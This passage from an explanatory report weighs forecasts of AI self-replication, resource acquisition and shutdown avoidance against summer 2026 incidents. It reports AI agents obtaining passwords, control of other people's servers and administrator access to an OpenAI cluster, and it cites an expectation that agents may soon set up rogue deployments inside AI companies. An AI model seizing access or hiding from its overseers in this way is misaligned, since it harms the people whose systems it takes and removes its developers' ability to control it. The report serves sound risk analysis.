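The two groups of forecasters would have moved closest together if evaluators had concluded that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". By early November 2026, neither METR nor AISI had drawn that conclusion from the summer's incidents.

The incidents provide some evidence about the second ability. OpenAI's agents obtained passwords, control of other people's servers and administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters. There is much less evidence about the other two. OpenAI does not describe any agent copying its own model to run elsewhere. Agents handed their work to other agents, but OpenAI had started all of them. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and many stopped when their runs ended. AISI shut down all of its agents within an hour.

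Cotra expects that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will be able to establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company. This is her personal view, and she says she was wrong about five important features of the incident before she investigated it. Such a deployment might not meet the forecasters' condition, because agents hiding on their developer's computers are not operating in the wild.

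The events of July still give the sceptics of 2023 some evidence about how likely the finding is. They had given it a 1 per cent chance, and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.0 per cent if the finding was made and 0.10 per cent if it was not. A sceptic with those views who now thinks the finding has a 10 per cent chance should raise her overall estimate of the risk from about 0.11 to 0.19 per cent.
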